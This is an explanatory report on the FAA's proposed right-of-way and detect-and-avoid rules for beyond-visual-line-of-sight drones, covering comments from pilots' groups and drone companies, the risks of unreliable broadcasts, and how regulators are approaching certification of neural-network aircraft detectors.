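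AOPA also objects to where the FAA would require sensors to detect silent aircraft. The FAA chose Class B and C airspace because the most low-flying crewed aircraft are found near airports there. But aircraft in that airspace generally have to broadcast already, so silent ones are mostly those with broken equipment or special permission. Crop dusters, ultralights, seaplanes and balloons fly mainly in other airspace, where many don't need ADS-B Out. As a hypothetical example, if 100 aircraft a day fly low near a city airport and 1% are silent, a drone there shares the air with one silent aircraft a day. If only 10 a day fly low over a farming district but half are silent, a drone there shares the air with five. High traffic is therefore not enough to justify the FAA's choice, because the FAA would also need to know what share of that traffic is silent.

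The FAA presumably singles out Category 5 areas because debris from a collision could hit people below. AOPA asks why giving crewed aircraft priority would protect people on the ground in Category 5 areas if giving drones priority is supposed to protect them in the other four categories. It also objects that pilots could not easily identify the boundaries. A pilot crossing a city could gain and lose right of way several times in a few minutes without knowing it.

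### Crop dusters and power lines

The agricultural pilots have the most detailed data. Since 2016 they have given Mississippi State University more than 30,000 GPS flight logs. The university found that their aircraft average 38 feet above the ground while spraying and turning. The association estimates that the pilots fly 24.4 million miles a year at about that height over US cropland, not counting trips to and from the fields.

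A University of North Dakota study for ASSURE, the FAA-funded research group, used these logs and a survey of pilots to examine flights near obstacles. It found that crop dusters regularly pass within 25 feet of power lines. The curve fitted to a typical path out of a field came within about 3 to 6 feet of the line. These findings contradict, for crop dusters, the FAA's belief that crewed aircraft stay more than 50 feet away, which was part of its reason for setting the edge of a shielded area at that distance.

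The belief goes back to an advisory committee that the FAA set up in 2021 to recommend rules for BVLOS flights. In its 2022 report, the committee considered encounters in shielded areas unlikely because crewed aircraft "typically do not conduct operations near obstacles". According to the association, the committee relied on radar, which has poor coverage below 500 feet, and on ADS-B data collected when only about 10% of crop dusters had ADS-B Out. The committee's remit included crop spraying, but the FAA invited no representative of the crop-dusting industry. AOPA, a member of the committee, voted against the report, as did other crewed aviation groups.

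The FAA expects the owner of a power line to know which flights are likely nearby, and treats the owner's permission as a safeguard. But a power company has no particular reason to know which neighbouring fields will be sprayed from the air on a given morning, and the draft rule gives it no way to warn pilots about drones.

The logs do not show how often a crop duster would meet an inspection drone, and the FAA may not know either. The association cites a 2025 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, which says the team writing the rule asked the FAA's drone office whether inspection drones had encountered crewed aircraft. The office could supply the number of flights and hours, but it did not collect data on encounters in which a ground observer had spotted an aircraft and the operator had responded. Without that data, neither side can calculate a collision rate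 for shielded flights.

### Disagreement among drone companies

The drone industry does not have a single position. In *Rulemaking Watch*, Jennifer Ambrose summarises the comments that companies and associations sent the FAA in early 2026.

Amazon's delivery business, Prime Air, wants every Part 108 drone to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. It based its view on data from its own deliveries, and added that the same sensors help with birds, kites and other unexpected obstacles. Amazon already flies with such a system, so a requirement would cost it less than it would cost competitors that rely on broadcasts. Its support is still useful evidence that a delivery company can put the equipment on its drones and stay in business.

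On 1 October 2025 two of Amazon's MK30 drones flew into the same construction crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, an accident AOPA raised in its comments. According to AOPA, Amazon said its internal review had found no fault in the drones or their technology, and it resumed deliveries two days after the accident with extra checks for cranes. A crane is a very different target from an approaching aeroplane, so the accident is weak evidence of how well the drones detect aircraft. But it does show that a drone with a sensor on board can still hit an obstacle, so a requirement to "detect and avoid" would need a measured level of performance.

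The delivery company Wing opposes a general requirement to detect silent aircraft. It argues that the safety benefit would not justify the equipment's added weight and complexity in every type of operation. Weight matters because a heavier drone does more damage in a collision, as another company told GAO. But if a camera prevented half of all collisions with silent aircraft, its weight would have to more than double the average harm of the remaining collisions to leave the people in those aircraft worse off.

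AUVSI, the main trade association for uncrewed vehicles, asked the FAA to accept a mixture of measures, including ground-based surveillance, limits on where drones fly, flight planning, pausing a flight, and parachutes. This would suit the variety of drones better than requiring one type of sensor, but the measures do different things. Keeping drones away from busy places reduces the number of encounters, while a parachute protects people on the ground after something has gone wrong. Pausing a flight until an aircraft has passed works only if something has detected the aircraft, and of these measures, only ground-based surveillance can detect a crop duster that isn't broadcasting its position.

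The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected to any arrangement that moves responsibility for avoiding collisions from drone operators to the pilots of crewed aircraft.

### Making everyone broadcast

Another approach is to get more crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions. The Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, wants all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, while drones continue to yield to those that do. The Small UAV Coalition would let crewed aircraft keep their priority below 500 feet only if they broadcast. According to the FAA, some commenters considered compulsory broadcasting the only workable way to reduce the risk.

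The case for it is strong if nearly everyone complies. Suppose that a drone with ADS-B In just meets ASTM's risk ratio limit for broadcasting aircraft, 0.18, and does nothing about silent ones, whose pilots never see it. If a fraction *s* of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would happen without any system involve broadcasting aircraft, then

combined risk ratio = 0.18*s* + (1 − *s*)

If a drone also has a sensor for silent aircraft and just meets ASTM's limit of 0.30 for them, its ratio is 0.18*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*).

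| Share involving broadcasting aircraft | ADS-B In only | ADS-B In and a sensor for silent aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The extra sensor adds very little when almost all aircraft broadcast, which supports Wing's position. But when few aircraft broadcast, a drone without the sensor prevents hardly any NMACs, which supports the pilots' position. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what share of low-flying aircraft broadcast now and how quickly that share could rise.

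The share of aircraft broadcasting ADS-B Out could not reach 100%. AOPA counts at least 17,000 US aircraft without electrical systems, which cannot carry ordinary ADS-B Out equipment. A portable device with its own battery could solve that problem, but the FAA had not approved one for this purpose when it made its proposal. GAO found that the FAA had already written a standard for a simpler beacon, but that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the cost. Congress has also barred the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers. Some private pilots do not want to broadcast, because they fear the authorities will use the signals to enforce noise rules.

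The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to their owners. Its proposal instead encourages pilots to buy a device by letting them keep right of way over drones only if they have one. AOPA supports portable devices but objects to making right of way depend on them. It wants the FAA to subsidise them, just as the FAA offered a rebate for ADS-B Out before making it compulsory in much controlled airspace in 2020.

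Ultralight pilots may have no incentive to buy a broadcasting device. EAA officials told General Aviation News (2025) that US law classes ultralights as vehicles and already requires their pilots to avoid all aircraft, including drones. The draft requires drones to yield to "aircraft" that broadcast, so an ultralight pilot who bought a device might still have to give way.

### When a pilot is wrong about the broadcast

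Under the proposal, right of way would depend on whether the crewed aircraft is transmitting a radio signal. The pilot may be wrong about this, and the drone's operator knows only whether a signal has arrived. The table shows what happens when a drone that relies on ADS-B In meets a crewed aircraft in open country.

| Device on the crewed aircraft | What its pilot believes | Does the drone receive a signal? | Who has right of way | Who tries to give way |
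|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | It is working | Yes | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
| Working, but a hill blocks the signal | It is working | No | Crewed aircraft | Nobody |
| Failed | It is working | No | Drone | Nobody |
| None | There is none | No | Drone | The pilot, if they see the drone |

The drone's operator breaks the rule if a hill blocks the signal, and the pilot breaks it if the device has failed, in each case without any way of knowing it. The operator's screen looks the same in both cases, and the same again when the aircraft has no device or there is no aircraft. Investigators could work out afterwards who should have yielded, but neither the operator nor the pilot could do so in time to prevent the collision.

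In the 2006 collision over Brazil, the business jet's two professional pilots had not noticed that their transponder was off, even though they had a certified instrument panel. A crop duster or balloon pilot with a portable device strapped to the cockpit frame would be even less likely to notice that its battery was flat.

Even a working portable device can be hard to receive. The FAA tested such devices in 2024, and according to GAO's summary of the resulting report, there were three causes of signal loss: where in the cockpit the device is mounted, which way it points, and how the aircraft is built. The losses can multiply. If each cause halves the signal's power, one-eighth remains. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks to √(1/8), or about 35%, of its original value. A range of three nautical miles would fall to about one, cutting the warning time at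 150 knots from 72 seconds to 25.

The draft requires the chance of a device transmitting false data because of a malfunction to be below one in 1,000 per flight hour, and the position to be reliable to within half a nautical mile. That is about 3,000 feet, more than the 2,000-foot well clear distance for small drones, although satellite positions are usually much more accurate. The draft does not limit how often a device may stop transmitting altogether. That failure matters most here because it removes the pilot's right of way and hides the aircraft at the same time.

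AOPA also points out that the proposed devices would communicate directly with nearby aircraft and not with the FAA's ground stations. A drone company that gets its traffic data from those stations would not receive the devices' signals. AOPA therefore wants every drone to carry its own receiver, which the draft does not explicitly require.

Under Part 107, the drone always yields, whatever equipment either aircraft carries, so the pilot of a crewed aircraft always knows who has priority. But this rule can't prevent a collision with an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position unless the drone can detect it. If neither side can detect the other, a collision is equally likely whichever has right of way. The proposed change in priority would affect who is to blame, who has to buy equipment and how carefully each side looks out. The proposed sensor requirement would affect the number of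 collisions more directly, although both changes arrived in the same proposal and opponents often attack them together.

The FAA knew about part of this difficulty. In 2022, its advisory committee had recommended that aircraft without broadcasting equipment yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that the recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military flights allowed to switch it off, and that these aircraft's ability to give way was a problem. The proposal would protect them in Class B and C airspace, over the densest areas and near airports, but has the same weakness elsewhere.

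### The comments and the FAA's seven questions

The FAA said that it had received about 3,100 comments by October 2025 and that more than half discussed right of way. The Federal Register's entry for the proposal lists 1,025,014 comments, and the FAA does not explain the difference in its notice. Campaigns that send many copies of one letter could account for it.

Critics told the FAA that the rules would vary confusingly from place to place, and that crewed aircraft could not in practice yield to drones. Others objected to the proposed sensors as expensive and unproven. On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days and asked seven questions:

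1. Which alternative broadcasting devices are available today, what are they approved for, and can they warn the user of a malfunction?
2. Are they approved for the same purposes as ADS-B Out, what other benefits do they have, and can they keep the user anonymous?
3. How soon could manufacturers sell them in the United States once a standard exists?
4. Should they meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B Out?
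5. Would RTCA's existing standard, DO-282C, or another industry standard be suitable?
6. What are the drawbacks of requiring a malfunction indicator?
7. Are there other ways for crewed aircraft to make themselves electronically detectable?

All seven concern equipment for crewed aircraft. None covers how well a drone should detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position, or what a sensor would cost, although the FAA named detect and avoid among its reasons for reopening the discussion. The FAA also wrote that opponents of more equipment for crewed aircraft preferred sensors on drones "without offering solutions" to the practical problems. This suggests that in January the FAA was looking mainly to broadcasting to resolve the dispute.

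Ambrose reports that, in their answers, manufacturers generally considered DO-282C a sensible starting point, but several acknowledged that it does not meet all the draft's requirements. Wing recommended simple portable devices, such as uAvionix's SkyEcho, that existing ADS-B receivers can pick up. The chip maker Qualcomm proposed combining the mobile phone network with short-range local broadcasts. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association complained that the FAA had not defined electronic conspicuity clearly enough for people to comment on a standard for it. NBAA (2026) asked the FAA to set up a group of experts on the subject.

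Most commenters wanted devices to indicate a malfunction. ALPA agreed, but warned that more alerts could distract pilots, and that a device showing no fault could give them a false sense of security and make them look out less. In the earlier example, an indicator would help with the flat battery but not with the hill, where the device would be working properly.

### Other countries

In Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a crewed aircraft's general right of way over drones does not depend on whether it broadcasts its position. Since November 2025 Canada has allowed some lower-risk BVLOS flights without individual approval, mainly in uncontrolled airspace away from towns, but drone pilots must still give way to crewed aircraft. The EU requires crewed aircraft to be electronically conspicuous in U-space airspace, but the boundaries are published, so a pilot can check before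 take-off whether the requirement applies. The UK has a concept similar to shielded areas called an "atypical air environment", which is airspace where few crewed aircraft are likely to fly, such as that close to buildings or power lines. Its regulator uses the concept when deciding whether to authorise an individual operator.

### The missed deadline

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, but the FAA missed the deadline of 7 December 2026. The final rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, since 10 July and was still there on the morning of 8 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The proposal had also come out nearly 11 months late.

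On the day of the deadline, AUVSI urged the government to publish the rule along with Part 146, the companion rule for traffic service providers. It said operators had built their plans around the date, and asked for a clear way for companies with waivers to move to the new system. AOPA had instead asked for a revised proposal and another round of comments before any final rule.

Based on the comments, Ambrose expects that the final rule will require drones to use some form of electronic conspicuity and will reaffirm that crewed aircraft have the right of way, at least in low-altitude airspace with mixed traffic. Until the FAA publishes a final rule, BVLOS operators still need a waiver or an exemption, and small drones under Part 107 must still yield to all other aircraft.

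## Certifying learned components in aviation

A small drone can carry a camera to look for aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to pick out distant aeroplanes in the images. Aviation's method of approving software depends on a written description of what the program should do in each situation, but for a trained network, most of that information is in the training data.

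### How ordinary avionics software gets approved

The FAA and EASA accept RTCA's DO-178C, published in 2011, as the standard for software in aircraft. The process starts with a safety assessment, which gives each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. Higher levels require more evidence.

The evidence forms a chain from the purpose of the equipment to the code. A much simplified chain for a collision avoidance system might be:

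- **System requirement:** alert the pilot when an intruder will pass too close vertically.
- **Software requirement:** set a flag when the predicted vertical miss distance is below 400 feet.
- **Code:** a statement that compares the distance with 400 and sets the flag.
- **Tests:** distances of 399, 400 and 401 feet.

Every requirement must be traceable to code and a test, and every line of code to a requirement, so a reviewer can check why any line is there. Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary. Level D software needs no structural coverage. At Level C, tests must run every statement. Level B also requires tests to produce both outcomes of every decision, and Level A adds evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

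None of this shows that the requirements are right. Over the Potomac, TCAS blocked its resolution advisories exactly as its requirements specified.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose a system is required to report any aeroplane within two miles. Engineers would next have to specify, in terms of pixels, what an aeroplane looks like against cloud, haze and trees. They can't write that specification, so they collect labelled pictures and train a network on them, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels.

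The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the result as a broken link. The designer cannot derive detailed requirements from the general ones, because the trained network takes the place of the detailed requirements. The network may consist of thousands of numbers used in simple arithmetic, and no individual number corresponds to anything in the system requirement.

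Structural coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and one picture of an empty sky can run all of it without showing whether the network can detect an aeroplane.

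DO-178C still covers part of the work of certifying a learned component. The FAA proposes to treat the trained network as a mathematical function and the software that calculates it as ordinary software. Conventional methods can then show that the aircraft's computer calculates the function the engineers trained. But DO-178C has no method to determine whether that function finds aeroplanes reliably.

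### Whether ACAS X counts as machine learning

The FAA's roadmap lists ACAS X as an existing use of AI in aviation, with risk models "developed through machine learning". If that description is right, the FAA approved a learned system for airliners in 2020. This reading has some merit, because nobody wrote the millions of numbers in the logic table by hand, and no single number has its own requirement. The developers also tuned the costs against encounter models fitted to radar data. Dynamic programming, which produced the table, also underlies much of reinforcement learning.

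ACAS X can also be read as the product of optimisation. Katz and colleagues class its logic as dynamic programming, though they also link the approach's origins to "modern machine learning techniques". Its table is calculated from a written model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a written list of costs, so anyone who has both can recalculate an entry and get the same number. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves with exposure to data, and puts "search and optimisation methods" in a separate branch of AI. It doesn't mention ACAS X, but calculating the table seems to belong in that branch.

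For approval purposes, the ACAS Xu table is better described as optimised than learned, because a reviewer can read and challenge the model used to produce it. A neural network trained on images has no equivalent model to review. The neural networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table are learned however the table itself is described, although engineers can at least compare them with the table.

If ACAS X counted as machine learning, the draft industry standard for machine learning could not be used to approve it, even though the FAA already accepts the system. The draft covers software only up to Level C, and the FAA requires Level B for ACAS Xa's resolution advisories.

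### What a camera has to detect

A camera is a harder case because there is no table or formula that gives the right answer for each picture. Engineers can still write requirements for the results. Take the earlier example of a small drone and a light aeroplane meeting head-on at a combined 150 knots (253 feet per second). To stay within ASTM's limits for silent aircraft, the camera system would have to meet roughly these requirements:

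- **Range and probability of detection:** find the aeroplane by 10,900 feet in at least 50% of encounters, and by 4,800 feet in at least 70%.
- **False alarms:** keep them below 10% of the tracks encountered.
- **Tracking error:** measure the aeroplane's movement across the picture well enough to tell a collision course from a safe pass.

The range requirement depends on how long the drone takes to react. Dolph, Minwalla and colleagues, in *Detection and Tracking of Aircraft in the Far-Field*, cite a 2015 recommendation from a Canadian working group that the warning should come at

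warning time = 2 × evasion time + 15 seconds

where the evasion time runs from the start of the manoeuvre to the closest approach. In the example, the drone needs 30 seconds to descend 250 feet, and the aeroplane then takes another 8 to cover the last 2,000 feet. The evasion time is therefore 38 seconds and the warning time 91, so the aeroplane is still about 23,000 feet away when the warning is due. That is more than twice the 10,900 feet needed by a system that reacts in 5 seconds. The extra time allows for communication with a remote pilot, so an automatic system can manage with a much shorter range.

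Detecting an aircraft with a camera is demanding even at 10,900 feet. At that distance, a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 41-degree field of view shows a 36-foot wingspan as about 18 pixels, but the wing is less than one pixel thick and the fuselage only about two pixels wide. Seeing all the way round would take nine such cameras. A 170-degree lens covers far more sky with the same number of pixels, but shrinks the wingspan to about four. NASA researchers first tried 170-degree lenses to detect small drones, but the drones were not visible in much of the footage. Switching to 41-degree lenses improved detection substantially.

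Tracking is hardest when the danger is greatest. If both aircraft fly straight, the direction to the intruder changes at a rate of

relative speed × miss distance ÷ range²

An aeroplane 10,900 feet away that will miss by 2,000 feet moves across the view at about 0.24 degrees per second, or 23 pixels per second in the 41-degree camera. One on an exact collision course stays at the same point in the picture and slowly grows. If a gust rotates the drone by one degree, everything in the picture moves by 94 pixels, so the software has to remove the drone's own motion very accurately before it can measure the intruder's.

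### The conditions and the test data

A detection probability means little without the conditions in which it holds. Certification documents call these conditions the operational design domain. For a camera, they would include the light, the visibility, the types of aircraft to be detected, their angles of approach and the background behind them.

How well a camera detects aircraft depends heavily on the background. In one earlier trial that Dolph and colleagues review, an image filter that worked against the sky produced many false detections below the horizon, while a method based on changes between frames had poor range there. A drone at 400 feet would see a working crop duster against the ground, so a camera tested only against the sky could miss some of the aircraft that matter most in the dispute over right of way.

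Engineers can show that test data cover the conditions by dividing the conditions into combinations and counting the encounters in each. Three types of aircraft, three levels of visibility, three kinds of light, two backgrounds and four angles of approach make 216 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the detection probability is at least 70% takes nine encounters per combination with no misses, or 1,944 in all. But a detector with a true probability of 80% would detect all nine aircraft in a combination only 13% of the time. To give it a good chance of passing, the test would need roughly 120 encounters per combination, or about 26,000 in all.

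Developers are unlikely to fly 26,000 close encounters for one camera. They can pool combinations that behave alike or add artificial images, but then they have to justify the pooling or show that the images are realistic enough. The list of combinations may also leave out conditions nobody thought of, such as insects on the lens, and filling every cell in the table would not reveal the omission.

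### Results from flight trials

Published trials are much smaller. Dolph and colleagues describe one in which a ScanEagle drone with a camera made 22 head-on approaches to a Cessna 172 at a closing speed of 150 knots, as in the example. The average detection range was 1.48 km (about 4,900 feet) with a 5 mm lens and 2.14 km (about 7,000 feet) with an 8 mm lens, leaving 19 and 28 seconds before a collision. Both averages exceed the 4,800 feet needed to avoid an NMAC in the example, but fall far short of the 10,900 feet needed to stay well clear. The averages don't show how many encounters met either distance. The Cessna was always above the horizon and 500 feet higher than the drone, a setup that Dolph and colleagues consider a poor model of a collision course.

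In a trial with crewed aircraft, the system first detected the intruder at 1.35 to 2.96 km and began tracking it at 0.98 to 2.59 km, over four head-on and six crossing approaches. The gap between detecting and tracking matters because a drone can't plan a manoeuvre from a single detection. Another team compared a camera with radar in 16 head-on encounters. The camera had the longer range in good conditions and found the intruder first in six encounters. Weather affected the radar less.

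Dolph and colleagues filmed a light aeroplane and a fixed-wing drone from a multirotor drone, and processed the video afterwards. They concluded that a camera could give enough warning to stay well clear of both. Their method covers only objects above the horizon, and they warn that its horizon detection would not suit flights over mountains, rivers or roads.

These systems mostly used hand-designed image filters, so the results show what the task involves rather than how well a trained network performs. Dolph and colleagues also describe a system that used a neural network to classify parts of the image, but its developers had not related its performance to the distance a drone needs to avoid a collision.

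### Errors that last from frame to frame

Detection systems combine many frames, which helps only if errors in different frames have different causes. Suppose a network finds the aeroplane in 90% of thousands of separate test pictures. The software that Dolph and colleagues used processes 30 frames per second. If each miss were independent, the probability of missing the aeroplane in every frame for one second would be 0.1³⁰, or one in 10³⁰, a far lower failure rate than any real camera system achieves.

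Now suppose that one aeroplane in ten approaches in front of a hillside that hides it in every frame, and that the network always detects the other nine. The picture test still gives 90%, but the drone does nothing to avoid one aeroplane in ten. A simulator that samples detection independently in each frame would calculate a risk ratio close to zero for this camera, when the true ratio is at least 0.1.

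False alarms can also persist from frame to frame. Suppose the software needs five detections in a row to confirm an aircraft, and random noise causes a false detection at a given point in one frame in 1,000. The probability of noise causing five in a row there is 10⁻¹⁵. But a smudge on the lens can cause all five, and it stays at the same point in the picture, as an aeroplane on a collision course does.

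The same problem affects the amount of test data. If the correlation between any two frames of an encounter is ρ, then for estimating a detection rate, *n* frames are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1. The encounter is therefore a much better unit for counting tests than the frame. Developers should also keep all the frames of an encounter on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the network may be tested on pictures almost identical to ones it learned from.

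### EASA's guidance

EASA began with principles for all machine learning in aviation and has been turning them into rules. Its first concept paper, in 2021, covered systems that assist people (Level 1). A second issue in March 2024 added systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). A camera that points out traffic to a remote pilot would probably be Level 1, while a drone that detects and avoids aircraft with nobody supervising would be Level 3.

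The central idea is learning assurance, evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the main objectives of the second issue. Developers must show that their data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and keep records of how they produced each version of the model. They must also test the model on independent data and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. EASA also wants the system to record data in service for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

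One objective asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data. For a finished detector tested on *n* independent encounters, a standard result in statistics gives, with 95% confidence,

true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

With 22 encounters the margin is 26 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 600 encounters. If each of the 22 encounters lasted 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, counting all 19,800 frames as separate tests would wrongly give a margin below one point. The calculation based on encounters is valid only if the test encounters come from the same mix of conditions as the flights in service.

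EASA initially excluded software at Levels A and B from this route and allowed only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. EASA has already applied the concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 with supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) says a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September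 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). EASA's draft guidance therefore covers unsupervised drones, which its proposed rules do not.

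### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would add a stage for machine learning between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. In this stage, developers write requirements for the learned part, manage the data, train the model and check it against the requirements. They then have to show that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's equipment.

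SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises the August 2025 draft, which covered only supervised learning that ends before the equipment enters service, at Level C or below. The draft left out information security and human factors. A camera on a large drone might just fit within the Level C limit. The FAA's draft order for DAA radar classes false data as a major failure, which normally corresponds to Level C, and a camera doing the same job could well be classed the same way.

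The committee had received about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report on what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Approval of a learned system applies to one version, so a company may collect data in flight and retrain the model, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA considers learning systems a lower priority and a subject for research.

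Collins Aerospace provided an early test case with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design, intended conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could meet the existing requirements. The software was Level D, for which DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage. The network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing, so Collins had a reference to compare it with, which a camera system lacks.

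According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a model's precision, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Applicants must also specify how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions, and the training data must cover the full range of valid inputs. The FAA has objected that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product.

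The table compares the three approaches. The EASA column refers to the second concept paper.

| | EASA | ARP6983/ED-324 draft | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete, accurate, correctly labelled | Quality criteria; separate training, validation and test sets | Cover the full range of valid inputs |
| Learning | Supervised, before service; traceable records | Supervised, before service; defined development process | Before service; emphasis on the finished model |
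| Generalisation | Quantified limit and independent tests | Tests against requirements, before and after installation on the target equipment | Expected error, confidence and sensitivity |
| Monitoring | Data recording in service | Mainly concerns development | Existing programme for safety in service |
| Changes | Analyse the impact and repeat affected work | No learning in service | New safety assurance for each version |
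| Excluded at first | Levels A and B; Level 3 automation | Levels A and B; reinforcement learning; security and human factors | Learning in service, left to research |

In 2024, the FAA's roadmap estimated that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It scheduled a draft policy statement for late 2024 and papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

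### Whether testing the results is enough

ASTM's standard for small drones already allows any type of sensor and is based on measured results. On this view, a network is one more imperfect sensor, and a regulator needs to know how often it finds aircraft but doesn't need to know why it finds them. The FAA's position partly supports this view. Its existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function safely, and it expects them to be adequate for learned systems that do not change in service. Its roadmap also suggests an industry standard for testing some of these systems without examining their internal workings.

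The argument is strongest when the required performance is modest. If a system may let through three NMACs in ten, hundreds or thousands of encounters are enough to show that it meets the limit. Rare failures need far more testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in *N* hours takes about 3*N* hours without a failure. For ASTM's limits on misleading information, that means 3,000 flight hours in low-risk airspace and 30,000 in medium-risk airspace, which a delivery company with a large fleet could manage. The usual limit for a hazardous failure on an airliner is one in 10 million hours, which would require 30 million hours of testing, or more than 3,400 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

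Those who want more than outcome tests can also cite the FAA, which considers its existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems. Its *Technical Discipline* page states that assuring their safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The roadmap calls unexpected harmful behaviour the largest challenge, and a test can reveal such behaviour only if it includes the conditions that cause it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

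For small drones, the two positions overlap, because an outcome test is convincing only if its encounters represent the conditions in service, and showing that requires much of the work on data that EASA asks for. Detailed training records would add less, since a carefully documented network can still miss an aeroplane in front of a hillside. For software at Levels A and B, flight testing can't establish the required failure rates, and neither EASA's initial guidance nor the draft standard contains an alternative.

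Another option is run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the network and takes over if its output becomes unsafe. For a camera, a monitor could detect fog or darkness and send the drone home. It could not easily detect that the network had missed an aeroplane, because that would require another way of finding the aeroplane. The FAA asks a similar question about run-time assurance in general, which is why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be used as the main system.

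Retraining also complicates outcome tests because, as with the ACAS Xu networks, correcting one fault may create another. Developers can easily run the new version on recorded video, because the network does not affect the pictures until the drone starts to manoeuvre. But a recording used to correct the network is no longer an independent test, so developers need new encounters to check the correction.
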